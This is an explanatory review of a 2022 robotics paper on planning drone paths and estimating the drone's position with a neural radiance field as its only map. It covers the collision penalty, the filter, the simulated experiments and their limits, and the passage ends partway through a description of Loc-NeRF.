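# "Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World" (Adamkiewicz, Chen, Schwager and colleagues, 2022)

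## What is a neural radiance field, and what did the paper set out to do with one?

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a three-dimensional model of a scene, learned from ordinary photographs. It is a neural network that gives a density and a colour for each point in the scene. Software can use it to render views from places where nobody took a picture, which is why graphics researchers introduced NeRFs in 2020. In *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World* (2022), Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues used a NeRF as a robot's only map, both to plan a path around obstacles and to work out the robot's position from its camera images. They ran all of their experiments in simulation, with synthetic camera images and mostly with a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors).

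The seven authors worked in three Stanford departments. Michal Adamkiewicz, from computer science, and Timothy Chen, from aeronautics and astronautics, contributed equally and are listed first, followed by Adam Caccavale, Rachel Gardner, Preston Culbertson and Jeannette Bohg. Mac Schwager, who directs Stanford's Multi-Robot Systems Lab, is listed last, as the senior researcher on a robotics paper usually is. *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* received the manuscript on 9 September 2021, when NeRFs were about eighteen months old, and the authors posted a preprint that October. The journal accepted the paper on 20 January 2022, published it online on 11 February and printed it in the April issue.

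### How a NeRF turns photographs into a scene

In the original method, from *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020), the network takes three coordinates for a point in space and two angles for the direction from which a camera views it. It returns a colour (red, green and blue) and a density. The colour may change with the viewing direction, but the density depends only on the point. This makes physical sense, since the highlights on a polished table change as you walk past it but the table stays where it is. Each network represents one scene, so a new place needs new photographs and new training. The scene must also stay still while someone photographs it.

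To render a pixel, the software follows a straight line, or ray, from the camera out through that pixel into the scene. It adds up the colours it meets on the way, giving each point a weight for how likely light is to stop there:

$$C(\mathbf{r}) = \int_{t_n}^{t_f} T(t)\,\rho(\mathbf{r}(t))\,\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{r}(t),\mathbf{d})\,dt, \qquad T(t) = \exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\rho(\mathbf{r}(s))\,ds\right)$$

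Here $C(\mathbf{r})$ is the colour of the pixel. The ray is $\mathbf{r}(t) = \mathbf{o} + t\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{o}$ is the position of the camera, $\mathbf{d}$ the direction of the ray and $t$ the distance along it. The limits $t_n$ and $t_f$ are the nearest and farthest distances that count. $\rho$ is the density at a point and $\mathbf{c}$ the colour there as seen from direction $\mathbf{d}$. $T(t)$, the transmittance, is the fraction of light that gets from $t_n$ to $t$ without hitting anything, and $s$ just runs over the distances in between. (Mildenhall and colleagues write the density as $\sigma$; the navigation paper uses $\rho$.)

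In *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)*, Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall (2022) derive the exponential by treating the scene as a cloud of tiny glowing particles. Over a very short step $dt$, a ray hits a particle with probability $\rho\,dt$, so the fraction of rays still travelling is multiplied by $1 - \rho\,dt$. Over many steps, that fraction decays exponentially.

Suppose a ray crosses half a metre of haze with a constant density of 2 per metre. Density times distance is 1, so the haze lets through $e^{-1}$, about 37% of the light, and stops the other 63%. A second half metre of the same haze would let through 37% of that 37%, or roughly 14%. If the first half metre is grey and has an opaque red wall right behind it instead of more haze, the pixel is 63% grey and 37% red.

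Density is measured per metre and can be far larger than 1, so it is not a probability. A layer one centimetre thick with a density of 100 per metre stops as much light as the half metre of haze. In a good NeRF, empty air has a density near zero and an opaque wall shows up as a thin layer of very high density.

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a neural network, so it approximates it from samples. Mildenhall and colleagues divided each ray into intervals and drew a random point in each. They treated the density as constant between neighbouring points, which turns the integral into a sum. They did this in two passes, first with 64 points spread along the whole ray and then with 128 more concentrated where the first pass indicated something visible. The two passes use separate networks, and the second evaluates all 192 points, so each pixel requires 256 network evaluations.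 An image of 800 by 800 pixels requires about 164 million evaluations.

Training uses the same rendering step. The software picks a random batch of pixels from the photographs (4,096 at a time in the original work) and renders each one from its camera's known pose (position and orientation). It then measures the squared difference between the rendered and photographed colours. Every rendering operation is differentiable, so calculus gives the direction to adjust each network weight to reduce the error. Mildenhall and colleagues repeated this 100,000 to 300,000 times per scene, which took one or two days on a single graphics processor.

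The network learns where the surfaces are without being given their positions, because a single model has to match all the photographs. A patch of colour at the wrong distance might reproduce one photograph perfectly, but from a second camera it would land on the wrong pixels and raise the error. The camera poses have to be right for the same reason. They are known exactly for synthetic scenes, but for real photographs Mildenhall and colleagues estimated them with COLMAP, a program that recovers camera poses by comparing overlapping pictures.

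The number of photographs matters too. On synthetic objects, cutting the set from 100 images to 25 lowered the average peak signal-to-noise ratio of new views from 31.0 to 27.8 decibels (higher means a closer match to the true image). Nothing corrects the density in places that no photograph shows, so a robot that steers by the model relies on the photographs to cover the building. In *CATNIPS*, a follow-up from the same lab, Chen, Culbertson and Schwager (2023) warn that a few low-quality pictures with poor coverage produce a poor NeRF.

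### The maps robots usually plan in

Most robot planners use maps that directly record where solid matter is. The simplest is the occupancy grid, which divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and stores whether each one is occupied. In the more general version, as the survey *From 2D to 3D Cognition* (2025) defines it, the grid stores the probability that each voxel is occupied. To check for a collision, the planner looks up the voxels that the robot's body would cover. Halving the edge of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight, so finer grids need much more memory. The survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) still cites this cubic growth as the limit on a voxel grid's resolution.

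A mesh describes surfaces as connected flat polygons, usually triangles. The same 2026 survey calls the mesh the standard representation for physics engines, the programs that simulate moving bodies. If a mesh has no holes, every point is clearly inside or outside an object.

A signed distance function gives the distance from each point to the nearest surface, with a minus sign for points inside an object. If the centre of a round drone with a radius of 0.3 m is at a point where the function is 0.5 m, the drone has 0.2 m of clearance. The function also shows which way to move, because the distance grows fastest directly away from the obstacle. Planners that start from a rough path and improve it step by step need this information. Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues built *Voxblox* (2016) to supply it to small drones. Their system computes a grid of these distances during flight on a single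 processor core, but it needs a depth camera and a separate estimate of the drone's pose.

A NeRF assigns each point in space a density, which describes what happens to light there but not whether a drone would hit something. Chen and colleagues give this as the main difficulty in using NeRFs for safe navigation. The 2022 planner handles it by assuming that whatever tends to stop light also tends to stop a robot.

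Another mismatch is that training rewards correct colours, and correct shapes only so far as the colours depend on them. For example, a white haze slightly in front of a blank white wall renders almost the same pixels as the wall itself. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) finds that robotics researchers often judge scene models by image accuracy or rendering speed, although a robot depends on accurate geometry.

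### Why plan in a NeRF at all?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues had several reasons, and some hold up better than others.

The most distinctive feature of a NeRF is that it can produce pictures, so a robot can render the view it should have from any pose and compare that with what its camera records. An occupancy grid or a bare distance function cannot do this because it contains no colours. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also saw a use in planning, since the robot could "hallucinate" what it would see after an action it had not yet taken. The robot can therefore use the same model to plan a path and to work out where it is.

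The density is also a continuous function of position, and software can compute its gradient at any point by automatic differentiation, the same technique used to train the network. Adamkiewicz and colleagues contrast this with CHOMP, a well-known family of planners that stores distances on a finite grid and approximates gradients from neighbouring cells. A planner that improves its path by following gradients should benefit, at least if the gradients lead away from real obstacles. But a density that is flat in empty air and jumps at a wall gives less guidance far from obstacles than a distance function does.

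They also argued that NeRFs learn directly from photographs, "without needing precise feature extraction, matching, and alignment". This is only partly true, because the network needs none of those steps but COLMAP, the usual tool for getting the camera poses of real photographs, relies on them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite two methods from 2021 that estimate the poses along with the NeRF, so this dependence was already weakening. It did not affect their experiments, where the training images came from a simulator.

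The last reason was memory. The network weights in the original NeRF work took up 5 MB per scene, less than the input photographs, while a rival method for rendering new views needed more than 15 GB for one scene. The rival stored a large voxel grid for every input image to render pictures. A robot that only needs to avoid walls can use a far coarser grid, so these figures do not show how much memory a NeRF would save it.

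In 2021, the obvious objection to using NeRFs for robot control was speed. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cited new work that rendered 200 NeRF images per second on a graphics processor, which they considered fast enough to control a robot in real time. They expected other extensions to help, such as NeRFs for transparent or moving objects, and hoped that a single model might one day combine them all. Training soon became faster too, and by 2023 Chen and colleagues described it as taking seconds.

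### The task and what "vision-only" covers

The task is for a robot with one ordinary colour camera to travel from a starting state to a goal without hitting anything. The navigation is "vision-only" because the robot has no laser scanner, depth camera or satellite positioning.

The robot does get a lot of other information, though. Before it moves, it has a NeRF of the whole scene, trained offline, and an estimate of its starting state (position, orientation and velocities) with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It also has a mathematical model of its own motion, which predicts how a given command will change its state, and a record of the commands it has issued. So the method does not cover a robot that maps an unknown building as it moves through it, a robot that starts with no estimate of where it is, or a building where someone has moved the furniture since the training photos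 were taken. Adamkiewicz and colleagues list scenes with movable objects as future work.

Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues released their code as *nerf-nav*, and its instructions add two practical conditions. The NeRF and the motion model must use the same scale, or a one-metre movement of the drone will correspond to some other distance in the NeRF. The start and goal must also be in free space, which the user has to check by hand.

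Within these limits the paper claims three contributions:

- A trajectory planner that uses the NeRF's density to avoid collisions and produces only motions the robot can physically carry out.
- A state estimator that combines a prediction from the motion model with a comparison between the camera image and the NeRF's rendering.
- A loop that joins the two. The robot plans a path, carries out the first command, takes a picture, updates its estimate and plans again from there.

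The estimator builds on iNeRF, an earlier method that finds a camera's pose from a single image and a trained NeRF, and other researchers had already used NeRF-like models for mapping. Adamkiewicz and colleagues knew of no earlier method for planning with a NeRF. Their design is modular, whereas some vision-based drones at the time relied on end-to-end learning, which trains the whole process from images to motion together. Because the map is separate, a drone and a ground robot can use the same NeRF, each with its own motion model.

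Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in virtual scenes of a playground, the inside of a church, and Stonehenge. Each scene began as a mesh, an exact surface model. They rendered images from the mesh, trained a NeRF on those images, and had the robot plan using only the NeRF. They also rendered the robot's camera images from the mesh, along different routes from the training images. Because they had the mesh, they could check each path against the true surfaces, which would be hard in a real church. Working in simulation also avoided some problems of real scenes, such as errors in the estimated camera poses or daylight that changes between the photo session and the flight. They wrote that they would like to try the method next on quadrotors in real scenes.

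## How does the planner avoid obstacles when its map has no surfaces?

The planner assumes that places likely to stop light are also likely to stop a robot. Adamkiewicz and colleagues treat the chance that a place stops a ray of light as "a strong proxy for the probability of terminating a mass particle", meaning a small piece of the robot. The planner then looks for a path on which the robot's body passes through as little density as possible.

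Adamkiewicz and colleagues argue that a density is not an absolute occupancy, so their planner doesn't strictly forbid the robot from entering any region. A simpler planner would pick a density cutoff, treat every point above it as solid and forbid the robot to go there. But the cutoff is arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues object, and it reduces all the uncertainty in the density to a yes or no.

### Glass, smoke and bad photographs

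For brick, wood and stone the assumption is reasonable, since these materials stop both light and drones.

Glass is a dangerous exception because a clean window lets nearly all light through. A NeRF can therefore reproduce the photographs with almost no density where the pane is, and the planner would then treat the window as an opening. Reflections or dirt may leave some density there, but they are not a reliable safeguard. Adamkiewicz and colleagues mention transparent objects only when citing a project that used a NeRF to grasp them, and they report no test with a transparent obstacle.

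Smoke causes the opposite error. Nan's student seminar slides, *Robot Navigation in Neural Radiance Fields* (2024), list smoke and water among the materials a NeRF can capture. Under the assumption, the half metre of haze that stopped 63% of the light earlier would also have a 63% chance of stopping a piece of the drone, when the real chance is zero. Unless the haze filled the only doorway, the planner would go around it, which would waste energy but cause no damage.

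In badly photographed regions, the NeRF can place density in empty air, which blocks a free route, or miss density in a solid object, which opens a route through it. The inside of a solid object is an extreme case because no photograph shows it. If a stone's surface is opaque, the rendered images are the same whether its middle is dense or empty, so the planner depends on the surface layer to keep the robot out.

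In the Stanford student project *Neural Radiance Fields of Robots for Planning with Contact*, Sznaier Camps, Nagami and Low got poor geometry from real photographs. They wanted a drone to fly up to a target robot and grab it, so they needed to know where the target was dense. Their best NeRF rendered reasonable images, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels, but its shape only vaguely matched the robot. Photographs taken in flight, with motion blur and the target sometimes out of frame, produced much worse renderings. They ended up testing their path planning on a simulated target, whose NeRF was much crisper.

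This is weak evidence because the project covered only one object, and its best NeRF used only 32 sample points per ray in each pass, far fewer than the original method. Better training might have fixed part of the problem. But the result suggests that a planner that works in simulated scenes could have more trouble with real photographs.

### From density to a collision penalty

The software represents the robot's body as a set of points, usually a three-dimensional grid that fills its bounding box. Formula (1) of the paper, given here in simpler notation, puts an upper limit on the probability that the robot hits something during one time step:

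$$P(\text{collision}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(\mathbf{x}_i)\, s_i$$

A collision means that at least one of the $n$ body points hits something. On the right-hand side, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the position of point $i$ in the scene, $\rho(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the density there, and $s_i$ is the distance the point travels during the step.

Each product on the right follows from the model behind the rendering integral, in which density times a short distance is the probability that a ray hits a particle. The inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). The sum is therefore never too low, but it can be too high because neighbouring points on a drone tend to hit the same wall together, so some collisions are counted more than once.

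The preprint by Adamkiewicz and colleagues gives the inequality sign as "at least". The journal version has "at most", which agrees with Boole's inequality. The direction matters because keeping an upper bound small also keeps the collision probability small, whereas a small lower bound would still allow a collision to be certain. The preprint also describes the penalty as minimising the probability of collision, while the journal version describes it as minimising the upper bound on that probability.

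Suppose the body has eight points, one at each corner of a box, and each moves 0.05 m through a density of 0.4 per metre. Each point contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the sum is 0.16 and the chance of a collision in that step is at most 16%. If all eight points always hit or missed together, the true chance would be about 2%.

At a density of 40 per metre, each point contributes 2 and the sum is 16. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so 16 is neither a probability nor a useful upper bound on one. Density times distance approximates a probability only when the product is small. Here, the exponential from the rendering formula gives each point an 86% chance of hitting something. The sum still works as a penalty because it is a hundred times larger than before and shrinks as the robot moves into less dense regions. In one respect it works better than a true probability, which would stay near 1 as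 the robot moved from the middle of a wall towards its edge.

The formula gives no penalty to a motionless point, because the distance it travels is zero. That makes sense for a ray of light, but it means that a drone could hover inside a wall without penalty. A drone that starts inside a wall incurs a penalty only on its way out, so it matters that the user checks the start and goal by hand.

The penalty is a sum over body points, so adding points raises it even though the robot stays the same. If the grid goes from two points along each edge to four, the total rises from 8 points to 64 and the penalty grows roughly eightfold. A penalty of 0.16 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many points were summed.

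The formula also uses the density only at the body points' positions at each step. If a point moves 5 cm between steps, it could pass through a wall one centimetre thick without the wall adding anything for that point. With a fine grid of body points, the wall is less likely to be missed altogether, since some other point would probably land in it.

### How the planner builds a path

Twelve numbers describe a quadrotor's state, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Searching over all twelve at every step would be slow, and most combinations would be impossible to fly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues avoid this search by using a property called differential flatness, which means the planner can calculate the full state and all the commands from a smaller set of numbers, the flat outputs, and how they change over time. A quadrotor has four flat outputs, its three position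 coordinates and its yaw (the compass direction it faces).

This works because the rotors push only along the drone's upward axis. The positions at successive moments give the velocity and acceleration. The thrust must supply that acceleration and hold the drone up, which determines the thrust's strength and direction, and therefore the drone's tilt. For example, to accelerate forwards at 9.8 m/s², the drone must tilt by 45 degrees and push with about 1.4 times its weight. Changes in tilt from step to step give the rates of rotation, and changes in those rates give the turning forces.

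The planner describes a path as a list of waypoints, each with a position and a yaw, and computes everything else from neighbouring waypoints. So any list of waypoints corresponds to a motion that obeys the equations of flight. It may still call for more thrust than the motors have, because the planner's cost function sets no hard limit on commands and only makes strong ones expensive. That cost is formula (2) of the paper:

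$$J = \sum_{\tau=0}^{h}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\big(R_\tau \mathbf{b}_i + p(\sigma_\tau)\big)\, s_i \;+\; \mathbf{u}_\tau^{\top}\Gamma\,\mathbf{u}_\tau\right]$$

$\sigma_\tau$ is the waypoint at step $\tau$, and $h$ is the last step. The inner sum is the collision penalty from formula (1). $\mathbf{b}_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the robot's body, $R_\tau$ is the robot's rotation and $p(\sigma_\tau)$ is its position, so $R_\tau \mathbf{b}_i + p(\sigma_\tau)$ is the point's position in the scene. The last term is the control penalty, where $\mathbf{u}_\tau$ contains the commands and $\Gamma$ is a matrix of weights. In the simplest case, it squares each command, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results, so doubling a command quadruples its penalty.

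The planner starts with an initial path and improves it. That path can be a straight line from start to goal or a route found by A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes across a grid. Adamkiewicz and colleagues run A* on a coarse grid laid over the scene. A* usually needs to know which cells are blocked, so this step can reintroduce a density cutoff. When Chen and colleagues later reran the planner for comparison, they took its starting routes from a grid with a density cutoff of 100.

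Starting from the first guess, the software computes how the total cost would change if each waypoint moved slightly in each direction. It computes these gradients by automatic differentiation through both the NeRF and the flight equations. It then shifts all the waypoints a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. Adam, an optimiser mostly used to train neural networks, sets the size of each shift. Unlike NeRF training, which adjusts the network while the camera poses stay fixed, planning changes only the waypoints. In a toy example in the paper, the first path runs straight through a dense block, an intermediate one clips its corner and the final one goes around it.

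Earlier planners based on differential flatness joined a few hand-placed waypoints with smooth polynomial curves, and a computer can find the best such curves very efficiently. These planners could also account for obstacles, but to keep the problem easy to solve, the designer had to decide beforehand on which side to pass each one. Adamkiewicz and colleagues use more waypoints and let the optimiser move them. However, gradient descent may settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the result depends on the initial path.

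The planner minimises the sum of the collision and control penalties, so it can accept a collision if avoiding it would require too much control effort. Suppose one path clips the edge of a low-density obstacle, with a collision penalty of 0.16 and a control penalty of 1.0, while another stays clear, with no collision penalty but a control penalty of 1.3. The planner would choose the first path because its total is lower (1.16 against 1.3). With the denser obstacle from the earlier example, the first path's total would be 17, and the planner would choose the clear path. The outcome depends on the density, the number of body points and the weights in $\Gamma$, none of which is a safety limit that a user would recognise.

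Adamkiewicz and colleagues mention the alternative of a chance constraint, which would require the probability of collision to stay below a set limit, however much energy a riskier path might save. They did not use one because it would need "more sophisticated optimization techniques". Chen and colleagues later built a planner around a chance constraint.

### The planner experiments

The first experiment tested the assumption most directly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues planned a quadrotor flight through the virtual playground. As the optimisation ran, they measured the collision penalty from the NeRF and the volume of the robot that overlapped the ground-truth mesh. The two fell together, and by iteration 49 the overlap was zero, so the path was free of collisions with the true surfaces as well as with the NeRF's version of them.

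This is encouraging, but both quantities would fall in almost any run where the path moves out of an obstacle. A harder test would take many unrelated poses, including near misses, and check whether the penalty separates those that hit the mesh from those that don't. The paper includes no such test and no correlation coefficient for the match it describes.

The second experiment compared the planner with two established methods in the Stonehenge scene and counted a collision with the ground-truth mesh as a failure. One was minimum-snap planning, a polynomial method described above, which makes flight smooth by keeping snap, the fourth derivative of position, low. It started from the same A* waypoints as the planner, but its path had to pass exactly through them, and in the example shown the path clipped a column.

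The other method, rapidly-exploring random trees (RRT), grows a tree of randomly chosen positions until a branch reaches the goal. It needs a yes-or-no answer about collisions, so Adamkiewicz and colleagues first converted the NeRF into a mesh. They also modelled the drone as a sphere, because RRT picks positions without accounting for the drone's orientation. In the example, the RRT path avoided the stones but was so erratic that following it took a lot of control effort.

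Adamkiewicz and colleagues report that their planner had low control effort, a low NeRF collision cost and a low failure rate. The first two results are not surprising, since the planner minimises those quantities and the other two methods don't. The failure rate is a more independent measure, but it is based on very few flights. The text describes 10 trajectories, while the figure's caption gives averages over 20 initialisations, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One extra crash would raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points with 10 runs, or by 5 with 20. Even if none of 20 flights crashed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

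The comparison also doesn't test whether a NeRF is a better map than a conventional one, because both rival methods planned from the NeRF. It left out CHOMP, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe as perhaps the closest relative of their planner.

A separate Stonehenge example shows an advantage of waypoints that can move. The planner's first path went under one of the arches. Adamkiewicz and colleagues then simulated several steps of flight with random disturbances, which pushed the drone off course vertically. When they ran the optimiser again, the new path went over the arch. They note that existing planners based on differential flatness cannot easily switch to the other side of an obstacle. The soft penalty may help because it is finite even inside stone, so the path can pass through the arch while the optimiser is still moving it.

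The last planner experiment, set in the church, used a ground robot the size and shape of a couch that could drive in any direction. The robot had to turn to fit through a narrow gap, a challenge known as the piano movers' problem, and the planner found a path that did this. It could do so because the collision penalty is computed at points throughout the robot's body, so turning the robot changes the penalty. A sphere enclosing the whole couch, the kind of approximation used in the RRT comparison, would have been too wide for the gap whichever way the robot turned. The paper shows one such path and gives no success rate.

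This evidence supports the assumption only for solid, opaque scenes with good training images, and only for a few of those. Because the scenes came from meshes, the surfaces that block the camera's view are the same ones that count as collisions. The experiments mainly tested whether the NeRF had learned those surfaces accurately enough for the planner to avoid them, and on the reported paths it mostly had. A transparent obstacle, such as a glass door in the church, would have been a much harder test. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also say in the instructions for their code that their results come primarily from Stonehenge, a scene of large stones with open air between them.

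## How does the robot track its position from images, and did the whole system work?

After each command, the robot predicts its new position, then corrects the prediction by comparing its camera image with a NeRF rendering. In the simulated flights that Adamkiewicz and colleagues show, the complete system reached the goal without a collision. But they report no success rate, and the computation was about 60 times slower than real time.

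### iNeRF and the need for a good first guess

The correction step comes from *iNeRF* (2020), in which Yen-Chen, Rodriguez and colleagues reversed NeRF training. They kept the trained network fixed and searched for the pose of a camera that had taken a new picture. The software renders some pixels from a guessed pose and measures the same squared colour difference as in training, here called the photometric loss. It then adjusts the pose to lower the loss, and repeats these steps until the rendering lines up with the picture.

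Using all 307,200 pixels of a 640 by 480 image in one step would have taken more memory than any commercial graphics card had, so Yen-Chen and colleagues used at most 2,048 per step. Choosing pixels at random worked badly, because most fall on plain areas that look the same after a small camera movement. The team got better results with pixels near corners and other distinctive spots.

The method only finds the best pose near its starting guess. If a camera faces a row of identical columns and the guess is off by exactly one column, the rendered columns line up with the wrong ones in the picture. Any small movement makes the match worse, so the search stops at the wrong pose.

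To test this, Yen-Chen and colleagues started from poses that were off by up to 40 degrees and by up to 20 cm along each axis. On synthetic objects, with 1,024 pixels per step, 71% of the final poses were within 5 degrees of the true pose and 73% were within 5 cm. On real phone photographs of four scenes, these figures fell to 55% and 39%, even though the starting positions were off by at most 10 cm. They suggested that those NeRFs' coordinate system or the content of the scenes might explain the drop. With 2,048 pixels, more than 70% of the poses in the real scenes were within both limits. A hundred steps took about 20 seconds.

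### How the filter combines a prediction with a picture

A flying drone can make a much better first guess, because it has an estimate of where it was a moment ago and a record of the command it carried out. Adamkiewicz and colleagues use both in a filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of a changing state. The estimate consists of a mean $\mu$, which holds the best values for the twelve numbers in the drone's state, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how uncertain those values are and how their errors are correlated.

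The filter begins each step with a prediction, given by formulas (3) to (5) of the paper:

$$\mu_{t|t-1} = f(\mu_{t-1},\mathbf{u}_t), \qquad \Sigma_{t|t-1} = A_{t-1}\,\Sigma_{t-1}\,A_{t-1}^{\top} + Q_{t-1}$$

The subscript $t|t-1$ marks an estimate for step $t$ made before the image from that step arrives. The function $f$ is the motion model, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the last command. The matrix $A_{t-1}$ contains the derivatives of $f$, which show how an error in the old state affects the new one. $Q_{t-1}$ adds uncertainty for gusts and anything else the model leaves out.

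Then the camera takes a picture. A standard feature detector finds distinctive spots, and the filter selects 256 pixels, mostly around them. It looks for the state that minimises the cost in formula (6):

$$J(\mu_t) = \big\|C_{\mathcal{I}}(T_t) - I_t(\mathcal{I})\big\|^2_{S_t^{-1}} + \big\|\mu_{t|t-1} - \mu_t\big\|^2_{\Sigma_{t|t-1}^{-1}}$$

The left-hand term is the photometric loss from iNeRF. $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of chosen pixels, $I_t(\mathcal{I})$ is their colours in the picture, and $C_{\mathcal{I}}(T_t)$ is the colours the NeRF renders for the pose $T_t$ contained in $\mu_t$. $S_t$ is the assumed noise in the pixels. The right-hand term, the process loss, grows as the estimate moves away from the prediction. Each subscript is a weight, so moving away from the prediction raises the loss more when the prediction is more certain. The filter also discards pixels with unusually large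 errors.

The new uncertainty comes from the curvature of the cost at its minimum, in formula (7):

$$\Sigma_t = \left(\frac{\partial^2 J(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}^2}\bigg|_{\mathbf{x}=\mu_t}\right)^{-1}$$

The more steeply the cost function rises on all sides of its minimum, the narrower the range of states that fit the evidence and the smaller the uncertainty.

Take a drone that moves along a line. The motion model predicts a position of 1.00 m with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 cm). Suppose that the picture, taken alone, would put the drone at 1.20 m with a variance of 0.01. The cost is then

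$$J(x) = \frac{(x-1.20)^2}{0.01} + \frac{(x-1.00)^2}{0.04}$$

and its minimum is at 1.16 m. This is nearer to the picture's value because the picture has four times the weight. By the standard rule for combining two independent estimates, the variance of the result is 1/(100 + 25) = 0.008, lower than either variance alone.

Formulas (6) and (7) as printed give half the correct variance, because the paper leaves out the usual factor of one half in front of the cost. The second derivative of $J$ is 250, so the variance, its inverse, comes out as 0.004. The position estimate of 1.16 m stays the same, but the filter would underestimate the uncertainty and give the next prediction too much weight.

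The hand-set noise values probably matter more. In their tests, Adamkiewicz and colleagues gave the filter a motion variance of 0.1 for every component of the state. The disturbances they added to the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm, or a variance of 0.0004 square metres. If the state is in metres, the assumed variance was 250 times too large. The filter can still find a good position with these settings, but its covariance shouldn't be read as a measured error margin.

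The real filter uses the pixel colours directly in the cost, without first computing a separate position from the picture. In front of a blank wall, small movements hardly change the colours, so the photometric loss is almost flat and the estimate stays close to the prediction. The filter can also correct the velocity, which no single picture shows. If the drone is further ahead than predicted, it was probably flying faster than estimated, and the covariance matrix encodes this relationship between position and velocity errors.

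The filter also differs from iNeRF in how it handles rotations, which don't add up like ordinary numbers. Tipping a book forwards and then turning it leaves it in a different orientation from turning it and then tipping it. iNeRF adds up its corrections relative to the starting pose, whereas the filter applies each correction to the current pose. Adamkiewicz and colleagues report that this made convergence faster and smoother, but they give no measurements.

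### One flight, repeated 100 times

To test the filter, Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared it with a version of iNeRF in the Stonehenge scene. They expected plain iNeRF to lose track of the drone very quickly, so they gave it the motion model too. This baseline started each search from the pose the motion model predicted, but minimised only the photometric loss.

They ran 100 trials with random disturbances to the drone's motion. The standard deviations were 2 cm for position and 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) for orientation, and half those values for velocity and rotation rate. They had scaled the scene down to about 4 square metres and give the drone's volume as 0.5 cubic centimetres, about that of a large pea, so a typical position disturbance was larger than the drone.

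The filter had lower average errors in position, orientation and velocity, and its errors varied less between trials. The paper shows these errors only as curves over ten time steps. The axes reach about 0.3 m for position and 0.2 radians (11 degrees) for orientation, so both methods' average errors stayed below roughly those values. A position error near 0.3 m would still be large in a scene about 2 m across.

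All 100 trials used the same starting state and sequence of commands. They show that the filter's advantage persists under random noise on one short flight, but not how well the filter would work on other routes or in front of plainer surfaces. Its better velocity estimates are also partly due to how the comparison was set up, because the baseline's cost function doesn't depend on velocity.

### The complete loop

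The last experiment combined the filter with the planner. After each command and image, the software puts the new state estimate at the start of the path and optimises the remaining waypoints again. This is faster than planning from scratch because the old waypoints are usually still close to a good path.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues flew planned routes in the playground and Stonehenge scenes, with the same random disturbances as before. The flights scored worse on the planner's objective than the original plans because the drone had to correct for being pushed off course, but it avoided collisions and reached the goal. When the drone followed the original commands without using its camera images, it drifted off the plan and crashed.

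This shows that the loop needs the camera, but the comparison is easy, since almost any working position estimate would do better than flying without the camera. The paper also doesn't say how many flights the test included or what share succeeded. Kayalıbay, Mirchev and colleagues (2022) pointed out this gap in *Tracking and Planning with Spatial World Models*, where they tested their own navigation system on 200 tasks in each of six simulated floor plans. Their score, which is close to the plain success rate, was 0.92 with little motion noise and 0.46 with a lot. Their robot moved on a flat floor and had a depth camera, so these figures can't replace the missing ones. They do suggest that a success rate is of little use unless it's measured at several noise levels, and *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World* describes only one.

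The planner also used only the mean of the filter's estimate, not the uncertainty. Suppose the estimate puts the edge of the drone 10 cm from a stone. If the standard deviation is 1 cm, the drone is almost certainly clear, but if it is 10 cm, the drone has about a 16% chance of already touching the stone. The planner would produce the same path in both cases. Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote that they were working on using the uncertainty to reduce collision risk and on choosing paths that point the camera at more informative parts of the scene.

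Slow computation was the most obvious barrier to a real flight. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, the first plan took about 20 seconds for 2,500 iterations. Each later step covered only 0.1 seconds of flight but took about 2 seconds to replan and 4 seconds to estimate the state. Ten seconds of flight would therefore need about ten minutes of computing, which is workable in a simulator but not on a real drone.

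Most of the estimation time went into 300 rounds of rendering and adjusting, and only a quarter of a second into computing the curvature. Adamkiewicz and colleagues counted on faster NeRFs, perhaps with help from a computer on the ground, to make estimation fast enough. That hope was reasonable, because Kayalıbay and colleagues needed 2.72 seconds to render an image from a NeRF but only 0.05 seconds from a voxel grid.

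### What the simulated pictures leave out

The drone's pictures came from the mesh and the rendered ones from the NeRF, so the filter had to handle errors in the NeRF. But both sets came from the same virtual scene, and the paper describes no test with changed lighting, motion blur or moved objects.

Changed lighting is a problem because the photometric loss compares colours directly. If a cloud darkens the scene, every pixel differs from its rendering even at the correct pose, and a wrong pose that faces a darker part of the scene may fit better. Yen-Chen and colleagues had already warned that lighting and occlusion (something blocking the view) can severely affect iNeRF, which models neither. Motion blur smears the sharp edges that the filter relies on, and it is worst when the drone turns quickly, which is also when its position estimate is most in need of correction.

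If someone has moved a chair since the training photographs were taken, its pixels pull the estimate in the wrong direction. Discarding outliers should help more when the chair fills a small part of the picture than when it fills most of it.

### Loc-NeRF and a test on real data

*Loc-NeRF* (Maggio, Abate and colleagues, 2022) replaced the gradient search with a particle filter. The system keeps several hundred guessed poses, called particles, instead of improving a single guess. It moves each particle according to the robot's measured motion, plus some random noise, and compares a few dozen rendered pixels with the camera image. It then draws a new set of particles, favouring those that matched well. A particle's chance of being drawn is proportional to the inverse fourth power of its average squared pixel error, so halving that error makes it 16 times as likely to be drawn. As the particles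 gather in one place, the system uses fewer of them and adds less noise.

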